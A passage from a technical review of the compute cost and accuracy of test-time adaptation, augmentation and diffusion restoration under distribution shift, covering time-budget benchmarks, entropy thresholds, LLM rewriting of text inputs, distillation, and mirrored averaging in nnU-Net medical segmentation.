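In some tests, the method is allowed a fixed budget of extra seconds for the whole stream, as on a drone with a limited battery. Once the budget runs out, the method stops adapting. The budgets ranged from 1 to 32 seconds, while the plain classifier took about 31 seconds to process all the images of one corruption type.

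The table gives the usefulness of three methods, in per cent, averaged over the 15 corruption types. With no defence, it is always 18.2%. ETA is a version of EATA without its protection against forgetting. CMF also updates the classifier's weights, but filters the changes so that the classifier does not drift too far from the original.

| Condition | AdaBN | ETA | CMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 31.7 | 48.4 | 49.1 |
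| A batch every 39.9 ms | 30.8 | 18.7 | 11.5 |
| A batch every 159.6 ms | 31.7 | 48.4 | 48.9 |
| Threshold of 50 ms | 28.4 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Threshold of 1 second | 31.7 | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| Budget of 1 second | 31.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Budget of 32 seconds | 31.7 | 48.6 | 49.1 |

ETA and CMF scored very low with a one-second time limit because they reached it within the first 20 or so of 781 batches, when their batch-normalisation statistics were still unreliable. Their updates then stopped, and the frozen classifiers did no better than random guessing.

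With no time limit, CMF was the most accurate method on 10 of the 15 corruption types. Across 16 time settings and the 15 corruption types, it lost 211 of 240 comparisons, and in 79 it did worse than no defence. ETA won 103 of the comparisons, although it did not come first on any corruption type without a time limit. The best method also changed with the hardware and the network, so these rankings don't transfer directly to another system.

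Sreeram and colleagues left DDA and MEMO out of their tests because the methods' gains seemed unlikely to make up for the delay. For DDA, they cite the factor of 810 from the earlier benchmark. Their results are good evidence that accuracy without a time limit is a poor guide to usefulness under one, but they do not provide a second measurement of restoration.

### The three measures applied to MEMO and DDA

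The table gives a rough estimate of how the two methods would score, based on timings and accuracies from Gao and colleagues. It assumes ResNet-50 on one RTX 2080 Ti, images that arrive one at a time, and 0.04 seconds per image for the plain classifier.

| | MEMO | DDA |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest interval between images at which it beats no defence | 0.53 s | 8.5 s |
| Shortest threshold $T$ at which it beats no defence | 2.1 s | 23 s |
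| Images processed within a 32-second budget | 48 | 2 |

The first row comes from the rule for hard deadlines. DDA raises accuracy from 18.7% to 29.7%, so it must serve at least 63% of the images to beat the classifier alone, and 63% of 13.5 seconds gives an interval of 8.5 seconds. The required share rises with a better classifier. With ConvNeXt-B, DDA raises accuracy only from 45.6% to 49.4%, so it would have to serve 92% of the images. DiffPure has no such interval because it lowers accuracy even with unlimited time.

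How long users wait also depends on whether a method does its extra work before or after it returns a prediction. Tent returns its prediction after 41 milliseconds on the RTX 4080 and then takes another 56 milliseconds to update the weights, so a user who sends only one batch hardly notices the delay. MEMO and DDA must finish all their extra work before they return a prediction.

### More chips, slower streams and slower classifiers

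Extra hardware can provide the needed throughput. A camera that takes 30 frames a second would need about 405 chips like the one Gao and colleagues used to restore every frame with DDA, or 21 for MEMO. Processing frames in batches might reduce these numbers. But with DDA, each label would still arrive 13.5 seconds after its frame was taken. For averaging and MEMO, parallel processing could also shorten the delay.

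Neither benchmark tested plain averaging. On a chip that is already fully occupied, K copies take about K times as long as one, so $C$ is at least K. The formula then divides the 2.6-point gain from averaging 64 copies on ImageNet-R by 64, which leaves 0.04 points. If the chip has enough spare capacity to process all the copies at once, $C$ could be close to 1 and most of the gain would remain.

A stream that fully occupies the plain classifier is an extreme case. Alfarra and colleagues also tested streams up to 16 times slower, though only with five methods that update the classifier. EATA was the best of these at every speed, but other rankings changed. SAR overtook Tent once the stream was at least eight times slower than the classifier.

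Even with the stream slowed 16-fold, the formula gives errors of 80.6% for MEMO and 81.7% for DDA, compared with 82.0% for no defence. MEMO would reach its full accuracy only on a stream about 54 times slower than the classifier, and DDA only on one about 810 times slower.

In many applications, images arrive slowly enough for DDA to keep up. At 13.5 seconds per image, one chip can restore 6,400 photographs a day, while MEMO can process more than 120,000. Sreeram and colleagues mention wildlife camera traps as a setting where unpredictable damage occurs. If a trap takes a few hundred photographs a day and nobody looks at the results until the next morning, DDA can easily finish in time. The accuracy measured without a time limit then applies, and the remaining cost is electricity and hardware.

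$C$ also depends on the classifier, because the classifier sets the speed of the stream. DDA's denoising takes about the same time with any classifier, so using one ten times slower than ResNet-50 would lower $C$ from 810 to about 80 without making restoration any faster. Sreeram and colleagues prefer deadlines in milliseconds because installing a larger classifier doesn't slow down a camera. Even at a $C$ of 80, DDA's 3.8-point gain with ConvNeXt-B would shrink to about 0.05 points.

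### Other ways to spend the computation

Someone with extra inference time could run a better classifier instead of adding a defence. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, ResNet-50 with DDA scores 29.7%. Without a defence, ConvNeXt-B scores 45.6% and Swin-T, the weakest of the newer networks in those tests, scores 33.1%, each with one forward pass per image. ConvNeXt-B is also seven points more accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs.

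More training data helps too. Gao and colleagues measured 51.7% accuracy for a ConvNeXt-B pretrained on ImageNet-21K. The ordinary version scored 6.1 points lower, and reached 49.4% with DDA. The pretraining takes a lot of compute, but the amount doesn't depend on how many images the classifier later processes.

Restoration can still make sense for users who can't replace their classifier, for example because another company controls it or a regulator has approved it. It can also be added to the better classifier, for a smaller gain. But people usually keep an old, small network because they lack computing power, and a device that can't run ConvNeXt-B probably can't run a diffusion model either. ResNet-50, which shows DDA's largest gains, is therefore the least realistic classifier to pair it with.

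Training with heavier augmentation is another alternative to MEMO. Zhang and colleagues report an mCE of 53.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, compared with 69.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50 with MEMO, which needs almost a second per image. The network trained with heavier augmentation also has a lower error on ImageNet-R, at 53.2% against 58.8%. Adding MEMO to it lowers its mCE further, to 49.8. However, Mintun and colleagues found that gains from training recipes can shrink on unfamiliar corruptions.

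## Experiments on lowering the cost

Researchers have made diffusion restoration five to ten times faster while keeping about three-quarters of its accuracy gain with ResNet-50, but DDA would need to be 810 times faster to keep up with inputs arriving at the classifier's full speed. Other ways to save computation are to choose the altered copies more carefully, to treat only inputs the classifier is uncertain about, or to do the extra work during training.

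The savings are hard to compare because researchers measured running time for the faster restoration methods, forward passes for better-chosen copies, and the share of inputs treated for thresholds. None of the experiments described here used a time limit. The estimates below for a full-speed stream use the earlier rule that a method with relative adaptation speed $C$ keeps about $1/C$ of its gain.

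### Fewer denoising steps

Ordinary denoising steps are short because the network's noise prediction quickly becomes inaccurate as the image changes. DEIS (diffusion exponential integrator sampler) can take longer steps. It splits the denoising equation into a part that rescales the image, which it solves exactly for a step of any length, and a part that depends on the network's output. For the second part, it uses the outputs from earlier steps to estimate how the output will change during the next one.

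Gao and colleagues used DEIS to cut DDA's time from 13.5 to 2.4 seconds per image. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C fell from 29.7% to 27.0%, so the faster version kept 8.3 points of DDA's 11.0-point gain. It was still 2.3 points more accurate than MEMO, but took more than three times as long.

DDA usually takes 0.27 seconds per step, so it could run about nine steps in 2.4 seconds. The ten-step version of DDA that Tsai and colleagues tested did much worse. Their set-up also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that the choice of sampler matters when there are few steps.

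DEIS lets DDA beat the plain classifier on faster streams, with images as little as 1.7 seconds apart instead of 8.5. On a full-speed stream, however, $C$ would fall only from 810 to about 144, which would leave a gain of less than 0.1 points.

Sastry, Dumpala and Oore, in *DiffAug* (2024), removed the sequence of steps altogether. Their test-time method, DiffAug-Ensemble, works as follows:

1. Make nine copies of the image and add a different amount of noise to each, from 50 to 450 of the 1,000 noising steps.
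2. Estimate the clean image behind each copy in a single pass of the diffusion network, using the one-jump formula.
3. Classify the nine estimates and the original image, and average the ten predictions.

This method is test-time augmentation in which a diffusion model makes the copies. The nine diffusion passes are independent, so they can run as one batch, whereas DDA's 50 steps must run in sequence.

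On an Nvidia A40 GPU, DiffAug-Ensemble averaged 0.5 seconds per image and DDA averaged 4.75. Sastry and colleagues ran each method with the largest batch that fit in memory, so these figures measure throughput, and the wait for a single image may be longer.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, in per cent.

| Classifier | No defence | DDA, restored image only | DDA | DiffAug-Ensemble |
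|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.9 | 28.4 | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained with AugMix | 26.7 | 33.2 | 36.5 | 34.1 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 39.5 | 40.4 | 44.8 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 50.8 | 43.6 | 52.9 | 48.3 |

Sastry and colleagues describe their method as competitive with DDA and ten times faster. It is competitive when DDA uses only its restored images, but the full version of DDA, which also uses the prediction for the original image, was more accurate with all ten classifiers they tested.

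With ResNet-50, the difference comes entirely from the three noise types, on which DDA averaged 45.2% and DiffAug-Ensemble 27.3%. On the other 12 types, both averaged about 27%. One likely reason is that a single jump has no good noise level for grainy images. Too little added noise leaves the grain in place, and too much blurs the estimate.

ViT-B/16, a vision transformer and the strongest classifier in the table, was less accurate with DiffAug-Ensemble than with no defence. Its accuracy fell from 69.2% to 41.9% on fog, from 56.8% to 18.9% on low contrast, and from 39.8% to 25.9% on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but unaltered photographs. The original image contributes only a tenth of the final average in DiffAug-Ensemble, compared with half in DDA, so it offers less protection when restoration goes wrong.

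When Sastry and colleagues replaced the jump with one step of DPM-Solver, another fast sampler, the estimates were sharper and looked somewhat better, but accuracy with the AugMix-trained network fell from 34.1% to 31.8%. Carlini and colleagues had also found that a single blurry estimate was better for classification than a detailed picture made in many steps.

Consistency models also restore an image in one pass, because they are trained to turn an image at any noise level directly into a finished picture. Even a perfect one would be too slow for a full-speed stream if it were as large as the usual diffusion network. DiffPure's timings imply about 0.21 seconds per pass on an RTX 2080 Ti, or 1/64 of DDA's total time, which gives a $C$ of about 13. If such a model matched DDA's accuracy, its predicted error under the time limit would be 80.6%, compared with 68.5% for AdaBN. Reducing the time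 further would require a smaller network as well as fewer steps.

### Better copies for the same number of passes

For test-time augmentation, the first few copies already bring most of the possible benefit, so it matters which ones they are. Molchanov, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Greedy Policy Search*, choose them in advance:

1. Generate about 1,000 random combinations of alterations.
2. Run the classifier on a set of labelled source images altered in each of these ways, and store the predictions.
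3. Start with an empty list and add the combination that most improves the averaged prediction.
4. Repeat the third step until the list has the desired length.

The last two steps search the stored predictions, so they need no further forward passes. For ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues searched on 25,000 photographs, half of the validation set, so the second step took about 25 million passes. These would take about four hours at the speed Sreeram and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 on an RTX 4080, 0.6 milliseconds per image, plus the time to make the copies. After the search, using a list of K copies takes no more computation than using K ordinary crops. The lists also transferred well to other classifiers, so one search can be used for several networks.

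The search's results depend on how it scores an improvement. Counting correct labels was too noisy, and log loss penalised lists whose predictions were accurate but too confident or too cautious. Molchanov and colleagues therefore rescaled the confidence of each averaged prediction before computing its log loss. On CIFAR-100, a VGG network reached 82.2% accuracy with this score, compared with 81.2% when accuracy guided the search.

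One of their tests is also relevant to Kimura's advice to use the same alterations in training and at test time. They took an EfficientNet trained with RandAugment, which applies strong random alterations, and averaged its predictions over copies of each image altered with RandAugment. Even with many copies, this was less accurate than averaging over simple crops, zooms and mirror images.

On ImageNet-C, lists of augmentations chosen on uncorrupted images gave a lower mean corruption error than random crops and flips, so the search can help under distribution shift without examples of the corruptions. But it produces one fixed list for all images, and foggy and blurred images may need different augmentations.

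Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Learning Loss for Test-Time Augmentation*, choose altered copies separately for each image. A small extra network takes the image and predicts how large the classifier's loss would be after each possible alteration. The program then makes only the copies with the lowest predicted losses, classifies them and averages the results. It can use a single copy, which requires one pass of the classifier and one of the small network.

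For an image with defocus blur, the network tends to select sharpening or zooming in, and more often as the blur gets worse. Sharpening is a form of restoration that takes very little compute. By contrast, the confidence-based selection used with CLIP saves no classifier passes, since the program must classify all 64 copies to determine which ones to keep.

*Test-Time Augmentation Meets Variational Bayes* (2024) points out that choosing copies this way is equivalent to giving the rest a weight of zero. The method of Kim and colleagues therefore resembles the learned weights of Shanmugam and colleagues, except that its weights change from image to image. InstaAug, from *Learning Instance-Specific Augmentations by Capturing Local Invariances* (2022), learns a range of suitable alterations for each image and draws random copies from it. Training it around a fixed classifier takes less computation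 than training both together.

Unlike a fixed list, the loss predictor is a network that may fail on unfamiliar inputs. Kim and colleagues report that its choices carried over to types of corruption absent from its training. The predictor also needs labelled training images, because computing the loss requires the correct label.

### The average cost of a threshold

A program can also run the plain classifier first, and restore the image or make more copies only if its prediction is uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the program would accept a prediction of 95% "lighthouse" and 5% "cliff", which has an entropy of 0.20. A prediction of 80% and 20% has an entropy of 0.50 and would need the extra processing.

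Let $q$ be the share of inputs treated, and let $M$ be the full cost of a treated input, as a multiple of one plain classification. An untreated input costs 1, so the average cost is

$$(1-q)\cdot 1 + q\cdot M = 1 + q(M-1)$$

This assumes that the treatment reuses the first prediction, as DDA can when it averages the predictions for the original and restored images.

With DDA's $M$ of 810, treating 1% of the images raises the average compute per image to $1 + 0.01 \times 809 = 9.09$ times that of the plain classifier. The table gives the average for other combinations, using the earlier $C$ values for MEMO and DDA.

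| Method | $M$ | 1% treated | 10% treated | 50% treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over 30 copies | 30 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 15.5 |
| MEMO | 54 | 1.5 | 6.3 | 27.5 |
| DDA | 810 | 9.1 | 81.9 | 405.5 |

The same formula gives the share of inputs a system can treat within a given compute budget. With twice the compute of plain inference, it can use 30 augmented copies on 3.4% of its inputs, or DDA on only 0.12%.

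Treating a share $q$ of the inputs can raise accuracy by at most $q$, which happens only if the classifier got every treated input wrong and the treatment corrects them all. Treating 1% of the inputs with DDA adds at most one percentage point and takes nine times the computation. A threshold is therefore much more useful for a treatment that needs a moderate amount of computation than for one that needs a great deal. It does not shorten the wait for the inputs it selects.

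### Rewriting text inputs

The best worked example of a threshold comes from text classification. In *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024) used a seven-billion-parameter language model to write four new versions of each input, then averaged the classifier's predictions over these and the original. In their main method, they also included 16 training examples in the prompt and asked the model to write in the same style. This moves each input towards the source data, so the method combines averaging with a textual form of restoration.

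O'Brien and colleagues used BERT, a much smaller language model, as their main classifier and trained it separately for three tasks. For sentiment, they trained it on Amazon reviews and tested it on other kinds of text. For toxicity, they trained it on comments on news articles and tested it on three other collections, one of them designed to mislead classifiers. For news topics, they tested it on articles reworded as social media posts. They chose the entropy threshold using only labelled source data. The table gives BERT's accuracy on the shifted text, in per cent.

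| Task | No rewriting | All inputs rewritten | Uncertain inputs rewritten | Share rewritten | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 52.1 | 57.2 | 56.4 | 57% | 85% |
| Toxicity | 53.9 | 61.1 | 58.3 | 67% | 62% |
| News topics | 88.6 | 89.7 | about 89.1 | 4% | about half |

The threshold reduced the number of rewritten inputs by 58% on average. Much of that reduction comes from the news task, where rewriting helped little. The reductions were 43% for sentiment and 34% for toxicity.

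Rewriting a random share of the inputs would keep the same share of the gain. The entropy threshold did much better than this for news and clearly better for sentiment. For toxicity, it kept 62% of the gain while rewriting 67% of the inputs, so it was no better than random selection.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that accuracy mostly stopped improving after two rewrites, so the standard four may be more than necessary. On their code page, *LLM TTA*, they warn that generating rewrites is slow and provide stored ones to speed up repeated experiments. Stored rewrites would rarely help a system in use, because most of the text it receives is new.

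*Improving OOD Robustness via Background-Aware Test-Time-Augmentation* (Song, Ojo and Curry, 2026), a successor study, reports that four rewrites with the prompt of O'Brien and colleagues took 2.2 seconds for a film review and 5.0 seconds for a longer comment, using two different language models of seven to eight billion parameters. If a BERT pass takes 10 milliseconds, rewriting a film review takes about 220 times as long as a plain prediction. Rewriting only 4% of the inputs, as in the news task, would then add about nine times BERT's own running time to the average prediction.

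Song, Ojo and Curry rewrote every input and tried to get more accuracy from each rewrite. The older prompt includes the instruction "change the details of the text if necessary", which can lead the model to change the correct label along with the style. Their prompt allows only changes of style and lists what must stay the same for each task, such as the strength and target of an insult. Using their prompt took 12% to 19% longer.

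With GPT-4o as the rewriter, BERT's mean accuracy over seven test sets was 57.9% without rewriting, 58.1% with the older prompt and 69.4% with the new one. The new prompt also helped when smaller models did the rewriting. In toxicity detection with rewrites from the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, BERT scored 56.6% with the old prompt and 67.3% with the new one. The new prompt did less well on ToxiGen, a set of short sentences that leave little room to change the style without changing the meaning. Mean accuracy over three classifiers on that set fell from 66.0% to 64.9%.

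Storing the rewriting model's weights at lower precision is another possible saving. In a test on film reviews, reducing the precision from 16 bits to 8 lowered BERT's accuracy from 73.9% to 73.4%. That comparison did not include speed.

It can also be better to have the large model label the text directly than to have it rewrite the text for BERT. When O'Brien and colleagues tried this, their rewriting model scored 71.8% on the shifted toxicity data, almost 11 points more than BERT with rewriting. Labeling directly should also be faster, since a label is much shorter than four rewritten comments. However, BERT with rewriting was more accurate on the other two tasks.

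### Confident mistakes

An entropy threshold misses every input on which the classifier is confident and wrong, and distribution shift can produce many of these. In the news task, BERT misclassified 11.4% of the shifted inputs, but only 3.8% of the inputs had enough entropy to be rewritten. Even if BERT had misclassified all of the rewritten inputs, two-thirds of its errors would have fallen below the threshold and gone uncorrected.

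On the toxicity set designed to mislead classifiers, BERT was right only 30.5% of the time, whereas random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. BERT consistently favoured the wrong label, so its uncertainty is a poor guide to which inputs it will misclassify.

The share of inputs above the threshold is also hard to predict from source data. It ranged from 4% to 67% across the three tasks, and the average computation per input rises with it. An engineer who sets a threshold using clear-weather images doesn't know how many images will exceed it in fog, and so can't be sure the system has enough chips.

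A program can instead measure how unusual an input looks compared with the training data, as Lindner and colleagues do before they search for the upright view of an image. This can catch a high-confidence error on an unusual image. But if fog covers the camera's view for a week, every image looks unusual, $q$ approaches 1 and the threshold saves almost nothing.

### Paying once, during training

Distillation moves the cost from use to training. Engineers run the expensive method once on a collection of images and train a second classifier, the student, to give the same predictions in one pass. For averaging over K copies, the training loss for an image $x$ is

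$$-\sum_y \bar{p}_K(y \mid x)\,\log p_{student}(y \mid x)$$

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the averaged ones. For restoration, DDA's final probabilities take the place of $\bar{p}_K$.

Running DDA on ImageNet's 1.2 million training photographs would take about 188 days on the chip that Gao and colleagues used. After distillation, each prediction would need only one pass through the student model. Not counting the student's training, this saves computation once the system has classified about as many images as it used for distillation.

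The right training images are hard to find. On clean photographs, averaging adds only about one point of accuracy and restoration usually lowers it, so the student has to be trained on damaged images. If engineers create the damage, they know the correct labels, which are better training targets than the predictions of a method that is right 30% of the time. Distilling restoration makes more sense with unlabelled images from the actual shift, such as a fixed camera's photographs in fog. A program could restore these overnight and train the student on the results.

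Training can also reduce the need for extra copies. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) points out that people usually average a network's probabilities over altered copies at test time, but average its losses in training. By the convexity bound, the loss of the averaged prediction is never larger than the average of the losses, so a network trained on the loss of the averaged prediction can do well overall while still misclassifying some copies. Regularising for invariance instead encourages the network to give the same prediction for every copy. If the predictions become identical, one pass gives the same result as averaging.

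For restoration, Sastry and colleagues trained classifiers on the same single-jump estimates that DiffAug-Ensemble uses at test time. They added a random amount of noise to each training photograph, estimated the clean image in one pass and kept the original label. With heavy noise, the estimate from a photograph of a dog can look like a building, which would normally make it a harmful training example. But such estimates are visibly poor, so the classifier can learn to be less confident about images of that quality.

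The next table compares this training with running DDA on every image. It gives accuracy on ImageNet-C at severity 5, in per cent.

| Classifier | Ordinary training, one pass | DiffAug training, one pass | Ordinary training, with DDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 17.9 | 20.9 | 30.6 |
| ResNet-50 trained with AugMix | 26.7 | 29.5 | 36.5 |
| ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix | 39.5 | 41.2 | 44.8 |
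| ViT-B/16 | 50.8 | 52.8 | 52.9 |

Retraining gives the ordinary ResNet-50 about a quarter of DDA's improvement. It gives ViT-B/16 almost all of that improvement with no extra computation per image, and changes its accuracy on clean photographs by only 0.1 points. Running DDA on top of the retrained ViT-B/16 adds another 0.8 points.

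## What deployed systems and competitions do

In medical image segmentation, the standard software averages its predictions over eight mirrored copies of every scan unless the user switches this off. Several competition teams used fewer copies, or none, when running time counted towards their score.

Teams that deploy systems or enter competitions choose their methods under real hardware limits and deadlines, which laboratory timings can only approximate. Their choices are weaker evidence about accuracy than about inference cost, because the teams rarely run the same system with and without these methods on shifted data.

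### Eight mirrored copies in nnU-Net

nnU-Net is an open-source program that configures and trains segmentation networks for almost any collection of medical scans. These networks label each point of a scan, for example as liver, kidney or background. Wasserthal, Breit and colleagues (2022), in *TotalSegmentator*, describe it as the standard in the field.

A computed tomography (CT) scan is a three-dimensional block of X-ray measurements, and its points are called voxels. A program can mirror the block from left to right, from front to back and from top to bottom. It can apply or omit each of these three reflections, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, including the original. nnU-Net runs the network on all eight, mirrors the results back so that the voxels line up, and averages the probabilities:

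$$\bar{p}(y \mid x, v) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{g} p(y \mid gx, gv)$$

Here $v$ is a voxel, $g$ runs over the eight combinations of reflections, and $gv$ is where $g$ moves the voxel. The eight combinations form a group, so this is an average over a complete orbit. The guarantee for exact symmetries doesn't apply, however, because nearly everyone's liver is on the right, which makes a mirrored body less common than an ordinary one.

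nnU-Net averages predictions in two ways besides mirroring. It normally cuts a large scan into blocks that overlap by half in each direction, so most voxels lie in eight blocks, and it combines the predictions from all of them. It can also average over five networks trained on different parts of the data. With all three kinds of averaging, a typical voxel's label is based on 320 predictions (8 mirror orientations × 8 blocks × 5 networks).

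According to nnU-Net's documentation for version 1, users who find the program too slow can switch off the mirrored copies of the input, which makes prediction eight times faster but slightly lowers the quality. They can also use one network instead of five, which makes it another five times faster. The documentation gives no figure for the loss of quality.

*An optimized, robust and self-adapting framework for U-Net based medical image segmentation* documents NVIDIA's own version of nnU-Net, which, unlike the original, averages over the same reflections only if the user asks for it. Many users probably keep whichever default they get, so nnU-Net's popularity is not good evidence that its users have judged eight passes worth the time.

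### Why TotalSegmentator leaves out mirroring

TotalSegmentator is a ready-made nnU-Net model that finds 104 organs, bones, muscles and blood vessels in CT scans. Wasserthal and colleagues reported that more than 4,500 researchers had downloaded it. The US National Institutes of Health offers it on a computing cluster, with instructions in *TotalSegmentator on Biowulf*.

Wasserthal and colleagues removed mirroring from TotalSegmentator's training augmentations because the model could not properly tell left structures from right ones. They describe this change only for training, but mirrored copies at test time would cause a similar problem. The left kidney looks like a right kidney in a mirrored scan, so after the program mirrors the result back, the left kidney is labeled "right kidney", and averaging mixes the two labels. Swapping the labels of paired organs would fix that, but the network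 would still be working on mirrored bodies, which it never saw in training. TotalSegmentator therefore almost certainly runs without mirrored averaging, more for accuracy than to save compute.

The running time would also increase considerably. The next table gives the running times that Wasserthal and colleagues measured on an Nvidia RTX 3090, with an estimate for eight mirrored copies. The estimate is an upper limit because it multiplies the whole running time by eight, including steps such as loading and resizing the scan.

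| Slices in the scan | Coarse model (3 mm) | Fine model (1.5 mm) | Fine model with eight copies (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 | 34 s | 1 min 17 s | up to 10 min |
| 458 | 53 s | 2 min 49 s | up to 23 min |
| 824 | 1 min 23 s | 3 min 32 s | up to 28 min |

The coarse model, intended for users with less powerful computers, has a Dice score of 0.840, compared with 0.943 for the fine model. The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted region $A$ and the true region $B$ as $2|A \cap B| / (|A| + |B|)$, so 1 is a perfect match. On a second measure, which tolerates errors of up to 3 mm at the surface of an organ, both models score 0.966. A user who needs only approximate outlines can therefore use the coarse model and save more than half the time with little practical loss.

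### Competitions with a time limit

*The ULS23 Challenge* (2024) describes a competition to find tumours and other lesions in CT scans under a strict time limit. Because of this limit, the organisers switched off averaging predictions over mirrored copies in the baseline model, which was built on nnU-Net. The model took less than two seconds per scan region on an RTX 2080 Ti, so eight copies might have taken up to 16 seconds. The organisers note that averaging usually improves performance and recommend it when an immediate answer isn't needed.

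They also compared two models with and without averaging. Without it, a model trained partly on incompletely labelled scans did slightly better than the standard nnU-Net. Averaging increased its lead, especially on lesion types that the fully labelled training scans did not cover. A time limit can therefore affect which model looks better, as well as how accurate each one is.

A participant in another segmentation contest reported a similar choice on the organisers' forum (shipc1220, 2024, *The algorithm failed on one or more cases*). With mirroring off, the algorithm took about 40 seconds per case on an RTX 3090, and the participant warned that turning mirroring on can add a lot to the running time.

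FLARE is a series of abdominal organ segmentation competitions that rank entries on both accuracy and use of computing resources. The 2021 contest scored running time and peak GPU memory use alongside two measures of accuracy, according to *Efficient Context-Aware Network for Abdominal Multi-organ Segmentation* (2021). In 2022, the organisers scored GPU memory use over the whole run and added a measure of CPU use. The 2023 rules set tolerances of 15 seconds for running time and 4 gigabytes for GPU memory, so teams presumably gained nothing by going below them.

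FLARE also tests performance under distribution shift. All 361 training scans in 2021 came from two American centres and were taken at the same stage after an injection of contrast dye. Only five of the 100 test scans came from either centre, while half came from Nanjing University, and most of the test scans covered various stages of the dye's passage. In 2022, half of the 200 test patients had cancers of organs such as the stomach, bladder or ovaries, while the training scans showed diseases of the liver, kidney, spleen or pancreas.

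The entries reduced the computation in different ways:

- *DLUNet* (2022) kept three of nnU-Net's seven mirrored copies, which with the original makes four passes instead of eight. Its authors processed 50 scans in 0.67 hours on their own machine, or about 48 seconds each.
- *Combining Self-Training and Hybrid Architecture for Semi-supervised Abdominal Organ Segmentation* (2022) used a light network in two stages, the first to find the organs roughly and the second to outline them. It reports a Dice score of 0.896 and 18.6 seconds per scan, also on its authors' own machine.
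- Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting nnU-Net for Iterative Pseudo Labeling and Efficient Sliding Window Inference*, worked on the way nnU-Net moves from block to block through a scan. Their entry appears on the competition's list of award winners, Grand Challenge's *Awards*.

These results don't show how much accuracy the teams gave up for speed, because the entries differ in their networks, training methods and hardware, and no team entered the same system both with and without all eight copies. The teams' choices also reflect the scoring rules, and a hospital that analyses scans overnight would have less reason to save 30 seconds.

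One 2023 team used averaging in a stage that FLARE did not time, so the extra computation did not count against its ranking. FLARE provides many unlabeled scans, and teams often label them with one model and train a second on the results. In *Iterative Semi-Supervised Learning for Abdominal Organs and Tumor Segmentation* (2023), the first model averaged its predictions over reflections along all three axes to improve these labels. As in distillation, the team ran the extra passes once, before the test scans arrived.

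### Gains on X-rays from other collections

*FleXray* (2026) describes a system for outlining structures in X-ray images and gives results with and without extra computation. The full system runs five networks on the same inputs, which are the original image and several randomly altered copies, then undoes any reflection in the outputs and averages them. The paper reports tests on eight collections of real X-rays held out of training.

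Together, the five networks and the altered copies raised the mean Dice score from 0.866 to 0.875. A measure of the distance between the predicted and true outlines fell from 11.8 to 10.8 pixels. These gains are small for at least five times the computation, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the copies from that of the extra networks.

Averaging had a clearer benefit for false structures (ones the network outlined that were not in the image). Both the extra networks and the altered copies reduced these substantially, probably because false structures vary more between copies than slightly misplaced outlines do. A radiologist may care more about a bone that isn't there than about a one-pixel shift in an outline, so the average Dice score may understate the value of averaging here.

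### Rotated plankton

In *Producing Plankton Classifiers that are Robust to Dataset Shift*, Chen, Kyathanahally and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of averaging under a natural distribution shift. They sorted pictures from an underwater camera in Greifensee, a Swiss lake, into 35 classes of plankton and other objects.

The test images came from ten days not included in the main dataset, with up to 1,000 images per day. One small network's accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary test images to 77% on the new days, even though the shift should have been mild because the camera, its location and its depth stayed the same. Changes in how common each species was could explain only part of the drop, and the rest came from changes in how the classes looked.

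Chen and colleagues chose rotations because the accuracy loss depended partly on the organism's orientation, and because a rotated picture of plankton still looks like a real one. Crops would have added little, since most pictures show one organism centred on a black background. Adding mirror images brought no further advantage.

They settled on four evenly spaced angles because more angles took proportionally longer and brought little extra accuracy, as the variance formula predicts.

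They also tried training with alterations aimed at the features whose changes had done the most harm, such as colour, shape and size, and using an ensemble that averages over three separately trained networks. The table gives percentage accuracy on the ten new days for every combination with BEiT, a vision transformer.

| Other measures | No rotations | Four rotations | Gain from rotations | Passes per image with rotations |
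|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2 | 79.5 | +1.3 | 4 |
| Targeted training | 79.3 | 81.2 | +1.9 | 4 |
| Three networks | 82.1 | 82.4 | +0.3 | 12 |
| Both | 81.8 | 82.9 | +1.1 | 12 |

Rotations helped in all four comparisons, and the gains were about the same size as those from averaging on ordinary photographs. The smallest gain was about 30 images out of nearly 10,000 and could be due to chance.

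On their own, the three networks added 3.9 points with three passes per image, while four rotations added 1.3 points with four passes. This is probably because separately trained networks make less similar errors than one network does on four copies of the same image. The drawback is having to train all three networks.

The ecologists who use the system care more about the number of organisms in each class than about the label of any one picture. Chen and colleagues measured the mismatch between predicted and true counts on a scale from 0 to 1. The mismatch fell from 0.117 to 0.111 with rotations alone and to 0.085 with three networks. Adding rotations to the three networks quadrupled the computation but left the mismatch at 0.085.

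Chen and colleagues recommended the full combination. They acknowledge that they used the same ten days to choose the model and to measure its accuracy, so the final 82.9% is probably somewhat too high. They planned to retrain the model on all the labelled images before using it on a much larger unlabelled collection. Inference time is not a serious obstacle there, because the system keeps about 100 pictures an hour, each with several organisms, and nobody needs the counts within milliseconds.

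One of their attempts that did not improve accuracy was a very simple form of input restoration. They adjusted the colours of the new images to match the average and spread of the training images, which takes almost no computation.

### Averaging as an option in image libraries

General-purpose software mostly lets users decide whether to use test-time augmentation. MMYOLO is a library for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object and names it. According to its *TTA Related Notes*, test-time augmentation is off unless the user requests it during evaluation. The default policy then makes six copies of each image, one mirrored and one unmirrored at each of three sizes.

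The time a pass takes depends on the size of the image, so six copies don't take exactly six times as long as one. Doubling the width and height gives four times as many pixels and roughly four times the computation. For detection, the program must also map the boxes from each copy back to the original image and merge those that mark the same object.

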